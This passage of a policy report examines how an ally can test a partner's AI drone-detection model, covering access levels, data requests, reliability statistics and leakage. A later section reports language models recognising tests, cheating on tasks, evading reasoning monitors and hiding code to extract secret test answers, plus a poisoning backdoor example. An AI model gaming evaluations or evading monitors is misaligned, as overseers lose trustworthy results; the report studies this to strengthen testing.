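Latvia's experience is a good argument for speed. In the spring of 2026, it was unable to challenge repeated incursions by Ukrainian drones, which Russian jamming had apparently diverted. In response, it sent mobile teams to its eastern border with interceptors from Origin Robotics and Eraser, whose interceptor had missed its first target at Sēlija that same week. This was reasonable, because an interceptor that sometimes misses is better than none, and Latvia could not have waited for 32 countries to agree on an acceptable hit rate. Belgium had made a similar choice in November 2025 (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Belgium buys drone-on-drone tech made in Latvia*), well before any badge was available.

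A binding standard could also become outdated quickly. If NATO had fixed a minimum detection rate for slow quadcopters, companies would have an incentive to keep optimising for them while attackers moved on to something faster. Scores are easier to revise than a binding standard, and even a low score gives a buyer information.

But scores set no minimum standard. To save money, an ally may buy a product that scored three out of ten, then connect it to an air defence network that its neighbours also use. The neighbours' operators would have to deal with its false alarms, although their governments never accepted that risk. A binding minimum standard would protect them. It would also give the receiving state a definite requirement to put in a contract, whereas the meaning of "eight out of ten" could change the next time the test is revised.

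UK Defence Journal reports that NATO hopes the badge will become a de facto requirement for companies. If it does, suppliers and buyers will treat it much like a certificate, even though it has no agreed minimum or settled rule on updates, both of which a certificate should have.

NATO could make some testing rules binding before others. Detection thresholds and target drones change quickly, so they could stay flexible. The definition of a detection, the records that testers keep, and a supplier's duty to declare every retrained model change much more slowly, so members could make those compulsory now without delaying anyone's purchase. An ally that disagreed with the score could then use the records to work out its own.

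An ally interested in a catalogued system may learn more by leasing it. Nexithon Technologies reports that countries can test a leased system for six months before deciding whether to buy. Tests at the ally's own airfield would include its weather, operators and birds, which a badge from Sēlija could not cover.

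## Deciding what access to ask for when data and weights are withheld

The supplying state has ruled out handing over the drone model's training imagery and weights, but it could still offer anything from a few pages of description to a week of tests where the weights are kept. The receiving state should work out what it needs before it asks, since each extra item exposes the supplier a little more and may need another official's permission.

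Researchers who study AI audits often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they don't all define these terms the same way. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means a limited view of a model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means the logs and configuration of the system around the model, with no view of the model's internals. A supplier that promised "grey-box access" could honestly deliver either one, so it is safer to list the specific items wanted.

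### A ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, the supplier provides only documents. The receiving state can read what the developers trained the model on, how they tested it and where they know it fails. It can't check any of this, and it learns little about how the model would perform at its own airfield unless the developers filmed somewhere similar. The supplier's main risk is that the list of known failures leaks.

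At the next level of access, the supplier provides a running model that takes in video and returns detections. The receiving state can then test the model on its own footage, including footage of gulls. It still can't see why the model missed a drone, or how close it came to missing the ones it found. The supplier risks having the model copied, because someone who sends in enough images and keeps the answers can use them to train an imitation. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the receiving state also has to hand over footage of its own defences. Running the model on a sealed computer at the receiving state's site avoids this.

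Caps on the number of queries may prevent statistically significant results, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns about commercial models. One airfield camera at 25 frames per second would use up a cap of 10,000 frames a day in less than seven minutes. The same paper warns that safeguards around a model can hide what the model itself can do. If the software around the drone model drops any detection that lasts fewer than five frames, a tester would be measuring the filter along with the model. That is fine if the receiving state will use the same filter, but not if its own command system does the filtering.

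With richer outputs, the receiving state also sees confidence scores. A detector typically gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and reports only those above a threshold. Suppose the receiving state wants a model that finds the drone in at least 90 flights out of 100 and raises no more than two false alarms a day. At a threshold of 0.5, the model finds the drone in 95 flights but raises 40 false alarms a day, so without the scores the state would reject it. With the scores, its engineers could try other thresholds on the same recordings and might find that at 0.7 the model meets both requirements, finding the drone in 91 flights and raising two false alarms a day.

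Scores don't explain a failure, and they are riskier for the supplier than plain detections. Someone testing camouflage can see whether each dab of paint lowers the score, instead of waiting for the detection to vanish. Rounding the scores to one decimal place would slow that testing down and still let an ally choose a threshold.

Supervised inspection at the supplier's site is the lowest level of access that lets visitors browse. They can look through training images, labels, code and internal test results on the supplier's computers and investigate anything they suspect is wrong, but they can't take copies. They might notice, for example, that one labelling contractor marked distant gulls as drones. They won't see anything the supplier withholds, and a week of browsing won't show how the model performs in winter conditions in their own country.

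The supplier's risk here is that visitors will remember what they see. For audits of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential material but stay out of competitive decisions. A receiving state that followed this advice would not send the engineers who are building its own drone detector. A small country with only six people who understand the subject could struggle to find anyone else to send.

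The highest level of access is a sealed computing environment. The receiving state writes a test program, the supplier loads it next to the weights, and only results that both sides agreed on come out. The program can use the weights without anyone reading them, for instance to calculate which small change to a picture would do most to hide a drone. The supplier may fear that the program will be used to smuggle out the weights, but limiting the output makes this very slow. A model with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes. A report of 1,000 numbers takes up about four kilobytes, so copying out the whole model would take some 50,000 reports.

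The drawback is that each new question needs a new program and a new approval. The receiving state also needs some assurance that the weights in the sealed environment match those in its fielded box. Checking this is a separate problem that calls for special hardware or mathematical proofs.

### How much a tester misses from outside

The best-known case against relying on black-box tests is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). It argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs tend to find the failures they think to look for, can't test a system's parts separately, and struggle to diagnose what went wrong. Auditors with the weights can calculate attacks instead of guessing them, and can retrain a model slightly to bring out hidden behaviour. The paper also calls for access to documents, data and the developers' own test results. It draws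 on existing research and does not measure how much auditors miss.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, we can't tell which mattered more.

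In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models that had undergone training meant to remove harmful knowledge. They compared attacks that used only inputs with attacks that altered a model's internals. Further training undid even the best removal methods within 16 steps. The researchers concluded that tests of inputs and outputs can only set a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. In early 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described black-box access, which allows only such tests, as typical of most third-party evaluations.

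All this work concerns language models, which can produce almost any text, whereas the drone model can only draw boxes on a picture. The receiving state mostly wants to know how often the model misses drones in ordinary conditions, and black-box tests measure that directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and lists among its advantages that the tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. For a drone detector, the results reflect practice only if the test footage resembles what the cameras would see at the airfield.

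Outside tests are bad at detecting sabotage. Suppose someone slipped a few hundred doctored pictures into a public image collection, and a model trained on it learned to ignore any drone with a yellow cross on its underside. Testing the model on a million frames of ordinary drones would never reveal the problem. An evaluator who could browse the training images might spot the crosses, and one who could see only the list of data sources might at least ask who had vetted that collection. An ally is unlikely to plant such a flaw, but it could easily pass one on without knowing.

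### Which documents are worth asking for

The model and data cards that American guidance recommends are a good start, but the receiving state should ask for counts as well as descriptions. "Varied weather" could mean 40,000 pictures of snow or 40. A table showing the number of training images by drone type, season, background and camera would provide those counts without revealing the images.

A software bill of materials lists every package inside a component, with its version. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, the receiving state can check within minutes whether its drone detector contains that package. A similar list for data would name each collection the training images came from and any existing model the developers started from. Testers need this list too, because if they unknowingly test the model on public drone videos it was trained on, its score will be far too high.

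A failure log records each mistake that developers or users noticed, with the date, the version, the conditions and any fix. If a model has been in service for a year, an empty log is a bad sign, because it more likely means that nobody checked for mistakes than that the model made none.

Full test records should include the flights that testers discarded. The certificate might report 950 detections in 1,000 flights, while the range log shows 1,060 take-offs. Testers can have innocent reasons to discard a flight, such as a dead battery. But if the model missed the drone in all 60 discarded flights, its detection rate falls from 95% to just under 90%, which is below what the receiving state requires.

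### A request list for the drone model

The receiving state's request could look like this, with a reason for each item that the supplier's officials can show to their own superiors:

1. Counts of training images by drone type, season, background and camera. The airfield has snow for four months of the year, and testers will begin there if the counts are low.
2. Lists of software packages and data sources, renewed with every version. The cybersecurity staff need them before they let the box onto the air defence network.
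3. The failure log and the records of every flight, including discarded ones. Analysts have to recount the results under their own 400-metre rule.
4. The model in a sealed computer at the airfield, with no cap on queries and no outgoing connection. Footage of the airfield's defences then stays in the country.
5. Confidence scores for every candidate, including those below the supplier's threshold. The operators can handle two false alarms a day, and only the scores show which setting achieves that.
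6. Two days at the supplier's site with 500 training images that the visitors draw at random. If 25 of the labels are wrong, so are roughly 5% of the labels in the whole collection. The hosts must not choose the sample, or it will be a tidy one.
7. A worst-case test in a sealed environment, but only if detections will cue a gun. For alerts to an operator who also has a radar, it is probably not worth months of negotiation.

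If the receiving state can get only one of these, it should choose the sealed computer, because no document can replace a test on its own footage. Some refusals can be worked around. A supplier that won't release scores might agree to run the same recordings at three thresholds, and one that won't admit foreign visitors might let its own government's quality inspectors draw the 500 images.

The list leaves out the weights. Engineers could learn something from them, but the receiving state would have to guard them, and asking for them might lead a cautious export-control office to refuse everything else. They would be worth pressing for if the state wanted to repair or retrain the model on its own. Britain wanted roughly this kind of independence with a fighter aircraft.

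### What F-35 partners got instead of the source code

Eight partner countries helped the United States pay to develop the F-35 fighter. Britain contributed the most of the eight, about $2 billion. It wanted enough of the technology, including source code, to maintain and upgrade its jets without American permission. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft otherwise. That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair declared that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s, and in December Britain signed up for the next phase of the programme.

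The code still stayed in the United States. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get it, including Britain. An American facility would make the software changes and send new versions to everyone who flew the jet.

Partners did get a say over mission data files, which describe the radars and other threats an aircraft may meet in a particular region. The F-35 compares what its sensors detect with these files, and if an entry is missing, it may fail to identify a hostile radar. Australia, Canada and Britain set up a joint laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to program their files, and Norway and Italy set up another there. They can prepare files for the regions they care about, but they do so on an American base with American tools. Israel negotiated different terms. It added some of its own systems to its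 jets and in 2020 received one equipped as a test aircraft.

This dispute was more about changing software than checking it, and much of what partners needed to change was in the data files. The drone model has similar parts that an ally could change without seeing any weights. The supplier could let its ally set the threshold for each type of drone, or mask the corner of the picture where a motorway causes false alarms. Several allies could also share a laboratory where they train the model further on new kinds of drone.

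But the comparison doesn't hold for that last step, because adding one radar to a library leaves the other entries unchanged, while further training can make a model lose what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). A shared laboratory for AI would therefore have to rerun a full set of test clips after every change.

The laboratories did not end the partners' dependence either. When European politicians worried in March 2025 that Washington could disable their jets, the American programme office replied that the F-35 has no "kill switch". But a supplier hardly needs one if it can withhold the upgrades and spare parts that the aircraft relies on.

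### Training on Ukraine's data without taking it away

Ukraine lets allies use its battlefield imagery without handing it over. Developers bring their models to Avengers Labs, the defence ministry's image collection, and train them there. According to the law firm Asters, the legal basis dates from 12 March 2026, when Ukraine's cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310 on an experimental project for military AI. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* says the training takes place "without direct access to sensitive databases".

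Companies have to apply. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, officials screen out applicants that have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses in Russia, operate in occupied territory or are under sanctions. The first Ukrainian firms have signed licences with the ministry. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, and the collection keeps growing.

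Livingstone reports that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but Britain was the first foreign partner to get access to the systems Ukraine trains its models on. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which the two leaders signed on 24 August 2026, keeps each country's data under that country's sovereignty and lists "joint assurance" among the two governments' tasks. Few agreements on military AI mention assurance. However, the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the details to later arrangements.

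The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* names three British start-ups in pilot projects: Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables that detect intruders around a base, and another explores low-power chips. These early uses are quite different from a drone recogniser. In September the British ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose more projects, especially systems that work without satellite navigation. In Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, a defence source confirms that Britain might use the data to identify targets. Denmark joined on 18 November with a letter of intent and plans for a working group, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*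 (2026).

A separate Ukrainian platform is closer to the drone model's task. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a platform running on software from the American company Palantir, where more than 100 Ukrainian companies train, test and validate models on visual and thermal images of attack drones. An allied version could hold back some images and score every partner's model on them. Buyers would get comparable figures, and the images would stay on the platform.

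The arrangement makes it harder for a receiving state to learn what data a model was trained on, because a company that trains the model without direct access to the database may not know exactly. If Norway bought a drone recogniser from a British firm that had used Avengers Labs, and asked how many training images showed snow, the firm might have to ask Kyiv. Norway would then depend on two foreign governments for its evidence. Before signing, Norway should find out whether the firm's licence allows Ukraine to answer.

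The trained model has to leave the platform to be useful on a drone, and it contains some trace of the imagery. A licence therefore needs to settle who may buy the model and whether a buyer may run tests that could extract that trace.

### When secrecy rules block a willing ally

Ukraine could open its collection because one government controls it and chose to share it. Inside NATO, the rules may prevent a supplier from sharing even when it wants to.

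Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, complained in November 2026 that outdated security policies limit what classified information allies can share and so hold back the alliance's use of AI. The article credits the remarks to another outlet, Rapporteur. Sputnik is Russian state media, with an obvious interest in making NATO look dysfunctional, so its short paraphrase may have lost some nuance.

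The complaint is credible anyway, because a NATO official made a similar one in May. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026), the official said that the 32 members share even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. Secret footage of an airfield will be harder to share than commercial satellite pictures. In *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025), Chatham House had already urged the European members to champion a common approach to secure sharing across the alliance.

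Secrecy rules could stall a test of the drone model. The receiving state's video of its airfield is secret, and a computer that has processed secret video usually counts as secret too, so the sealed box can't simply go back to the supplier for repair. The test report combines the supplier's secret (when the model fails) with the receiving state's (what the airfield looks like), so neither government can show the report to a third ally without the other's consent.

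Looser rules would not necessarily produce more sharing. A supplier agrees to reveal its model's failures partly because it trusts the rules to keep that information from spreading, and each additional country that can read the report could leak it.

The receiving state can avoid some of the trouble without waiting for NATO. It could film its own quadcopters at a nearby civilian airfield, which has the same weather and gulls but no secret cameras. It could also put detection rates in a part of the test report that other allies may read, and camera positions and exact failure conditions in a restricted annex. The two governments should agree on what goes in each part before the first flight, because once a report is secret, both may have to approve any change.

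## Testing a partner's model from outside: how much evidence is enough

Suppose the supplying state grants the receiving state's top request and sends a sealed computer running the drone-detection model to the airfield. The receiving state's engineers can now fly quadcopters past their own cameras and count the alerts. Each flight needs a pilot, an observer and a few minutes of closed airspace, so the engineers have to decide in advance how many flights are enough.

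### Fifty-nine flights without a miss

The easiest test to plan is a zero-failure test, which the model passes only if it never misses. The planners choose R, the reliability they want to show, and C, the confidence they want in the result. Reliability here means the share of flights in which the model raises an alert in time.

If the model's true reliability were exactly R, it would detect the first drone with probability R, the first two with probability R × R, and n drones in a row with probability Rⁿ. A worse model would be even less likely to do so. The planners want a model that falls short of R to pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, so they need Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

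n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the state needs 59 flights, as in Jose (2023). Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 flights, close to the rule-of-thumb figure of 300 in Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*. Showing 99.9% takes 2,995, which matches a worked example in the documentation for the Python library `reliability`.

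The 95% confidence is how reliably the test rejects models that fall short, not how likely it is that a model that passed is good enough. If an agency tested 100 models that each detected slightly less than 95% of drones, about five would pass.

### Good models fail this test too

A model that detects 99% of quadcopters has only a 55% chance of completing 59 flights without a miss. The drone model's certificate gives a detection rate of 95%, and the receiving state requires 90%. Showing 90% takes 29 flights without a miss, a sample size that is common for heart valve parts according to *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* (2023). But a model that detects 95% of drones would pass this test only 23% of the time, so the state would probably reject a model that meets its requirement.

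The state can avoid this by flying more and allowing some misses. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) proposes choosing the number of trials and the number of allowed failures together, using the probability that the product will pass. For the drone model, the state could fly 200 times and allow up to 12 misses. A model that detects 90% would then pass about 3% of the time, and one that detects 95% would pass about 80% of the time.

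Before the first flight, the two governments have to fix these numbers and agree on what happens after a failure. A model that detects 90% of drones has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-flight test on a single attempt. If the supplier can start again after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 38%. Retraining makes this easy to overlook, because each new version seems like a new candidate even if it is no better than the last.

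A supplier can also tune the model to pass. The usual calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, but *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already adjusted their systems with the test in mind. The drone model's supplier, for example, could lower the alert threshold until every test drone sets off an alarm, but most gulls would then set one off too. The receiving state therefore has to measure misses and false alarms at the same threshold, and then use that threshold in service.

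### Twenty kinds of light and weather

A test result from clear daylight doesn't show how the model performs in fog at dusk. If the state distinguishes four kinds of light and five kinds of weather, it has 20 combinations to test. Showing 95% reliability in each one separately takes 20 × 59 = 1,180 flights. At 20 flights a day, that takes 59 days, plus any time the crews spend waiting for fog.

Few models would complete all 1,180 flights without a miss. Even one that detects 99.9% of drones in every combination would have only a 31% chance of doing so. Allowing one miss per combination would make such a model more likely to pass, but it would raise the number of flights needed per combination from 59 to 93.

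The state can run fewer flights in conditions where a miss would do less damage. If its radar works well in fog but loses low-flying drones in heavy rain, it should run the full 59 flights in rain and might need only ten in fog. It could also merge combinations that look alike on camera, which saves flights but risks hiding a failure in one of the merged combinations.

### When 40 flights are worth 11

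All these figures depend on treating each flight as a separate trial. Counting frames of recorded video instead would overstate the evidence. A 20-second flight at 25 frames per second produces 500 frames, but they all show the same drone in front of the same trees, and a model that detects the drone in one frame will probably detect it in the next. Playing the same clip 59 times adds no evidence, since a frozen model will normally produce the same output each time.

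Flights on the same day also have a lot in common, such as the light, the wind and the pilot. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flights per day and ρ measures how closely results on the same day resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Suppose a crew makes ten flights a day for four days, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 40 flights provide about as much evidence as 11 separate ones. If the crew made one flight a day for 40 days, all 40 would count as separate.

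Spreading the flights across more days, places and pilots is therefore often better than adding more flights. The same applies to the supplier's figures, so a certificate that reports 1,000 flights should also give the number of days, places and pilots.

### Adding the supplier's flights to one's own

The supplier has already flown many trials, and ignoring them would waste evidence. Suppose its records show 190 detections in 200 flights, a rate of 95%. The receiving state flies 40 trials of its own, spread over enough days to count as separate, and gets the same rate, with 38 detections.

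One way to combine them starts with a uniform prior, which treats every detection rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first flight. In practice this adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the record. The state then multiplies the supplier's detections and flights by a weight w, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them like its own:

estimate = (1 + 38 + 190w) / (2 + 40 + 200w)

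The prior has little influence after a few dozen flights. *Reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021) gives an example in which removing the prior raises the minimum number of trials only from 13 to 14. The weight can matter much more, as the estimates below show for two possible results at the airfield.

| Weight on the supplier's flights | Own result: 38 of 40 | Own result: 32 of 40 |
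|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.929 | 0.786 |
| 0.2 | 0.939 | 0.866 |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.901 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

When the airfield result is 38 of 40, the weight given to the supplier's flights barely changes the estimated detection rate, but it changes how sure the state can be. From its own flights alone, the state can be 95% sure only that the model detects more than about 85% of drones, which is below its 90% requirement. Adding the supplier's flights at half weight raises that lower limit to about 91%, and adding them at full weight raises it to about 92%. Using the supplier's data could save the state a hundred or more flights.

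With 32 detections in 40 flights, pooling is dangerous. The state's own flights leave only about a 2% chance that the model meets the 90% requirement. Full pooling gives an estimate of 0.921 and raises that chance to nearly 90%, because the supplier's 200 flights elsewhere outweigh the 40 at the airfield where the model will work. The pooled figure hides the conflict between the two sets of trials. If the true rate at the airfield were 95%, the chance of eight or more misses in 40 flights would be less than one in a thousand. Something probably differs between the trials, such as the cameras, the birds, the model version or the definition of a detection. The state should compare the two records before combining them, and if they disagree this much, it should leave out the supplier's until someone has found the reason.

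### Who chooses the weight?

The weight given to the supplier's trials is a judgement about how closely they resemble the receiver's, so no formula can supply it. The receiving state should write the weight down before its own flights begin. Otherwise, an official who wanted to field the model could choose a weight that justified doing so. If the flights produced 32 detections in 40, for example, any weight above about 0.48 would lift the estimate to at least 90%, and the official could propose 0.5 as a fair compromise.

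Giving every trial the same weight is crude. Suppose the supplier flew 120 of its 200 trials over dry sand and 80 over wet grass much like the airfield's. The state could count the 80 in full and give the 120 little or no weight. It would need the record of each flight to do this, which is another reason to ask for raw data instead of findings.

If the records are too thin for that, capping the weight given to the supplier's data is a reasonable fallback. At a weight of 0.2, the supplier's 200 flights count as 40, no more than the receiver's own 40. With 32 detections, the estimate is then 0.866, and the model fails. Analysts can also run the calculation at several weights from 0 to 1. If the decision is the same at all of them, the governments don't need to agree on a weight.

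An ally's general reputation for honesty shouldn't add much weight to its test results, because even honestly reported tests in a desert are little evidence of how a model will perform in drizzle.

### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often hostile drones appear, as well as on the model. Suppose the model examines tracks, each one a moving object that the sensors have followed for a while. It raises an alarm for 95% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones.

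In a quiet month, one track in 1,000 might be hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks, the 100 hostile ones produce 95 alarms and the 99,900 harmless ones produce 999, so only about 9% of the 1,094 alarms are real. During an attack, one track in 20 might be hostile. The same number of tracks then produces 4,750 real alarms and 950 false ones, so about 83% are real. The model has not changed, but an operator who spent the quiet month dismissing ten of every 11 alarms may be slow to believe the next alarm when an attack begins.

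The US Department of Defense distinguishes three measures that are easy to mix up. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, recall is the share of hostile tracks that the model finds, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. The department's example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. In the quiet month, a broken drone detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the working detector.

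Test sets tend to contain far more drones than an ordinary day does. If half the tracks in the supplier's test were hostile, 99% of the alarms would be real, and a certificate could truthfully report that figure. The receiving state should instead ask for recall and the false alarm rate, then apply its own estimate of how common hostile drones are.

For half the alarms to be real in the quiet month, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. By the zero-failure rule, showing a rate that low takes 2,995 harmless tracks without a false alarm. Collecting these is much cheaper than flying 2,995 drones, because gulls already fly past the cameras. The engineers only have to avoid counting a flock of 200 gulls as 200 independent tracks.

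### Test clips that nobody else has seen

A library of test clips is useful for checking new versions only while the developers haven't trained on it, and clips can leak from the library into the training data or the other way around.

The supplier learns something about the test clips from each complaint, even if the clips never leave the airfield. In autumn 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship language model of the American company OpenAI. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the variant rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when outside filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The fix may well work for other requests too, but the original set is weaker evidence of that because it prompted the fix.

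The receiving state can split its test clips in half. It uses the first half to find failures and describe them to the supplier, and keeps the second for the final decision. If the model improves from 80% to 96% on the first half but only to 84% on the second, the supplier has mostly fixed the examples it was told about.

Leakage can also happen in the other direction, when public videos from the training data end up in the test. Newly made material is a good defence. OpenAI worried about this with security flaws that were already public, and its *gpt 6 astra* describes a new test that the company built from flaws of the previous three months. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that, for a biology test, the company collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly.

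However, secret test material tends to be scarce. In a pass-fail test with 21 separate items, even a perfect score would show only that the model is at least about 87% reliable, at 95% confidence. Secret material is easier to produce at an airfield, where a crew can film a few dozen new clips each season and retire the oldest.

The US Department of Defense describes setting aside 10 to 30% of a developer's data for testing and reserving part of that for independent testers. An ally could ask those testers to run the new version of the model on their share and send the results. But the test data comes from the same collection as the training images, so it may have the same gaps, such as a lack of snow scenes.

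### Outside the tested conditions

The airfield has snow for four months of the year. Suppose the crew tests the model only in summer and finds that it detects 95% of drones, and drones are equally likely to appear in any month. If the model missed every drone in snow, it would detect 63% over the year, and if it missed none in snow, 97%. Thirty test flights in January would narrow that range a great deal, while a thousand more in summer would hardly narrow it.

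NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an AI testing standard from the American standards institute, describes test results as generally time-bound, particularly for AI, because a system's surroundings can change. An opponent may cause the change on purpose, for example by switching to smaller drones. A common way to spot such changes is to compare recent inputs with the test data. If 5% of the test clips showed drones smaller than a dinner plate and 40% of last month's tracks did, the old detection rate is no longer of much use to the state. The state can make this comparison without knowing which drones the model missed, but it shows only that conditions have changed. The state needs new test flights to find out whether detection has dropped.

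Engineers could add artificial snow to the summer clips. The US Department of Defense is wary of relying on such simulations, because a model can react to features that people would consider irrelevant. Snow that looks real to a person may therefore not affect the model as real snow does. Simulated snow is better for deciding where to fly next than for adding to the count.

Some suppliers will offer the model only inside a finished product, so testers can't feed it clips. In that case, the department recommends testing the whole system for the weaknesses typical of learned models. A crew might fly the same route twice, the second time five metres higher or with a different paint colour, and see whether the small change produces a very different result.

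Sampling also can't exclude behaviour that only a rare, deliberately planted input would set off, however many ordinary trials the model passes.

### Planning models that recognise a test

Unlike a drone detector, a language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose the supplying state also offers a language model that drafts air defence plans, such as where to move three launchers before a storm. If the model recognises a test and plans more carefully than it does in everyday use, its test results will look better than its everyday work.

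Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has been growing in the most capable models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, reports the main findings of OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Forkast reports that the outside tester Apollo Research had already found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

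Models from more than one company can tell tests from real use better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

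Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on it unprompted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers one of the more direct pieces of evidence on the latter. It describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, was given a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, anyone who had seen only the 7% figure would underestimate how often the model cheats on this task without the added line.

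The developers have published less about how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior than about the awareness itself. Anthropic judged that this awareness affected a real choice by its closely related model Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much. An ally that sees the 43% figure may therefore still not know whether to trust the test results more or less.

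Asking the planning model to show its reasoning won't settle whether it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights and found an internal signal in each that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the strength of the signal was a poor guide to which answers contained one. The receiving state can't read this signal because it has no access to the model's internals. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results weren't reliable.

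Some models go further and look for the answers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. A receiving state that tests a planning model should therefore keep the marking scheme on a separate computer.

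Counting successes works badly in these circumstances. The zero-failure rule assumes that trials resemble use, so 299 good plans in a row show little if the model identified all 299 as exercises. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The receiving state can still run the same planning task twice, once with a line announcing a test and once without, and compare the plans. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one provides limited reassurance because the model may have suspected a test both times. The state can check how realistic its exercises are by mixing their transcripts with those of real planning sessions and asking the model which is which, as Li and colleagues did, though this relies on the model answering honestly.

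The state could also have the model draft plans for real problems alongside the planning staff for several months, while the staff make every decision without using its drafts. Officers could afterwards compare the model's plans with their own. This is slow, and most weeks at an airfield are uneventful, so the trial would include few of the crises for which the state wants the model.

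## Checking that the fielded model is the one that was tested

Suppose the drone model passes the 200-flight test at the airfield with 191 detections and nine misses. Six weeks later, the supplying state sends an update, and the test report no longer describes the model in use.

If the tested box stays at the airfield and nobody updates it, a locked room and tamper-evident seals are enough. But the receiving state will want updates, boxes for its other airfields, and a replacement when one breaks. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the state never has custody of it and has to find out whether the fielded version is the same as the tested one without looking inside either.

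### Sixty-four characters for a whole model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one weight out of 100 million changes about half the bits in the hash. Nobody has published a practical way to recover the file from such a hash, or to make a second file with the same hash. The supplying state can therefore share the drone model's hash without sharing the model.

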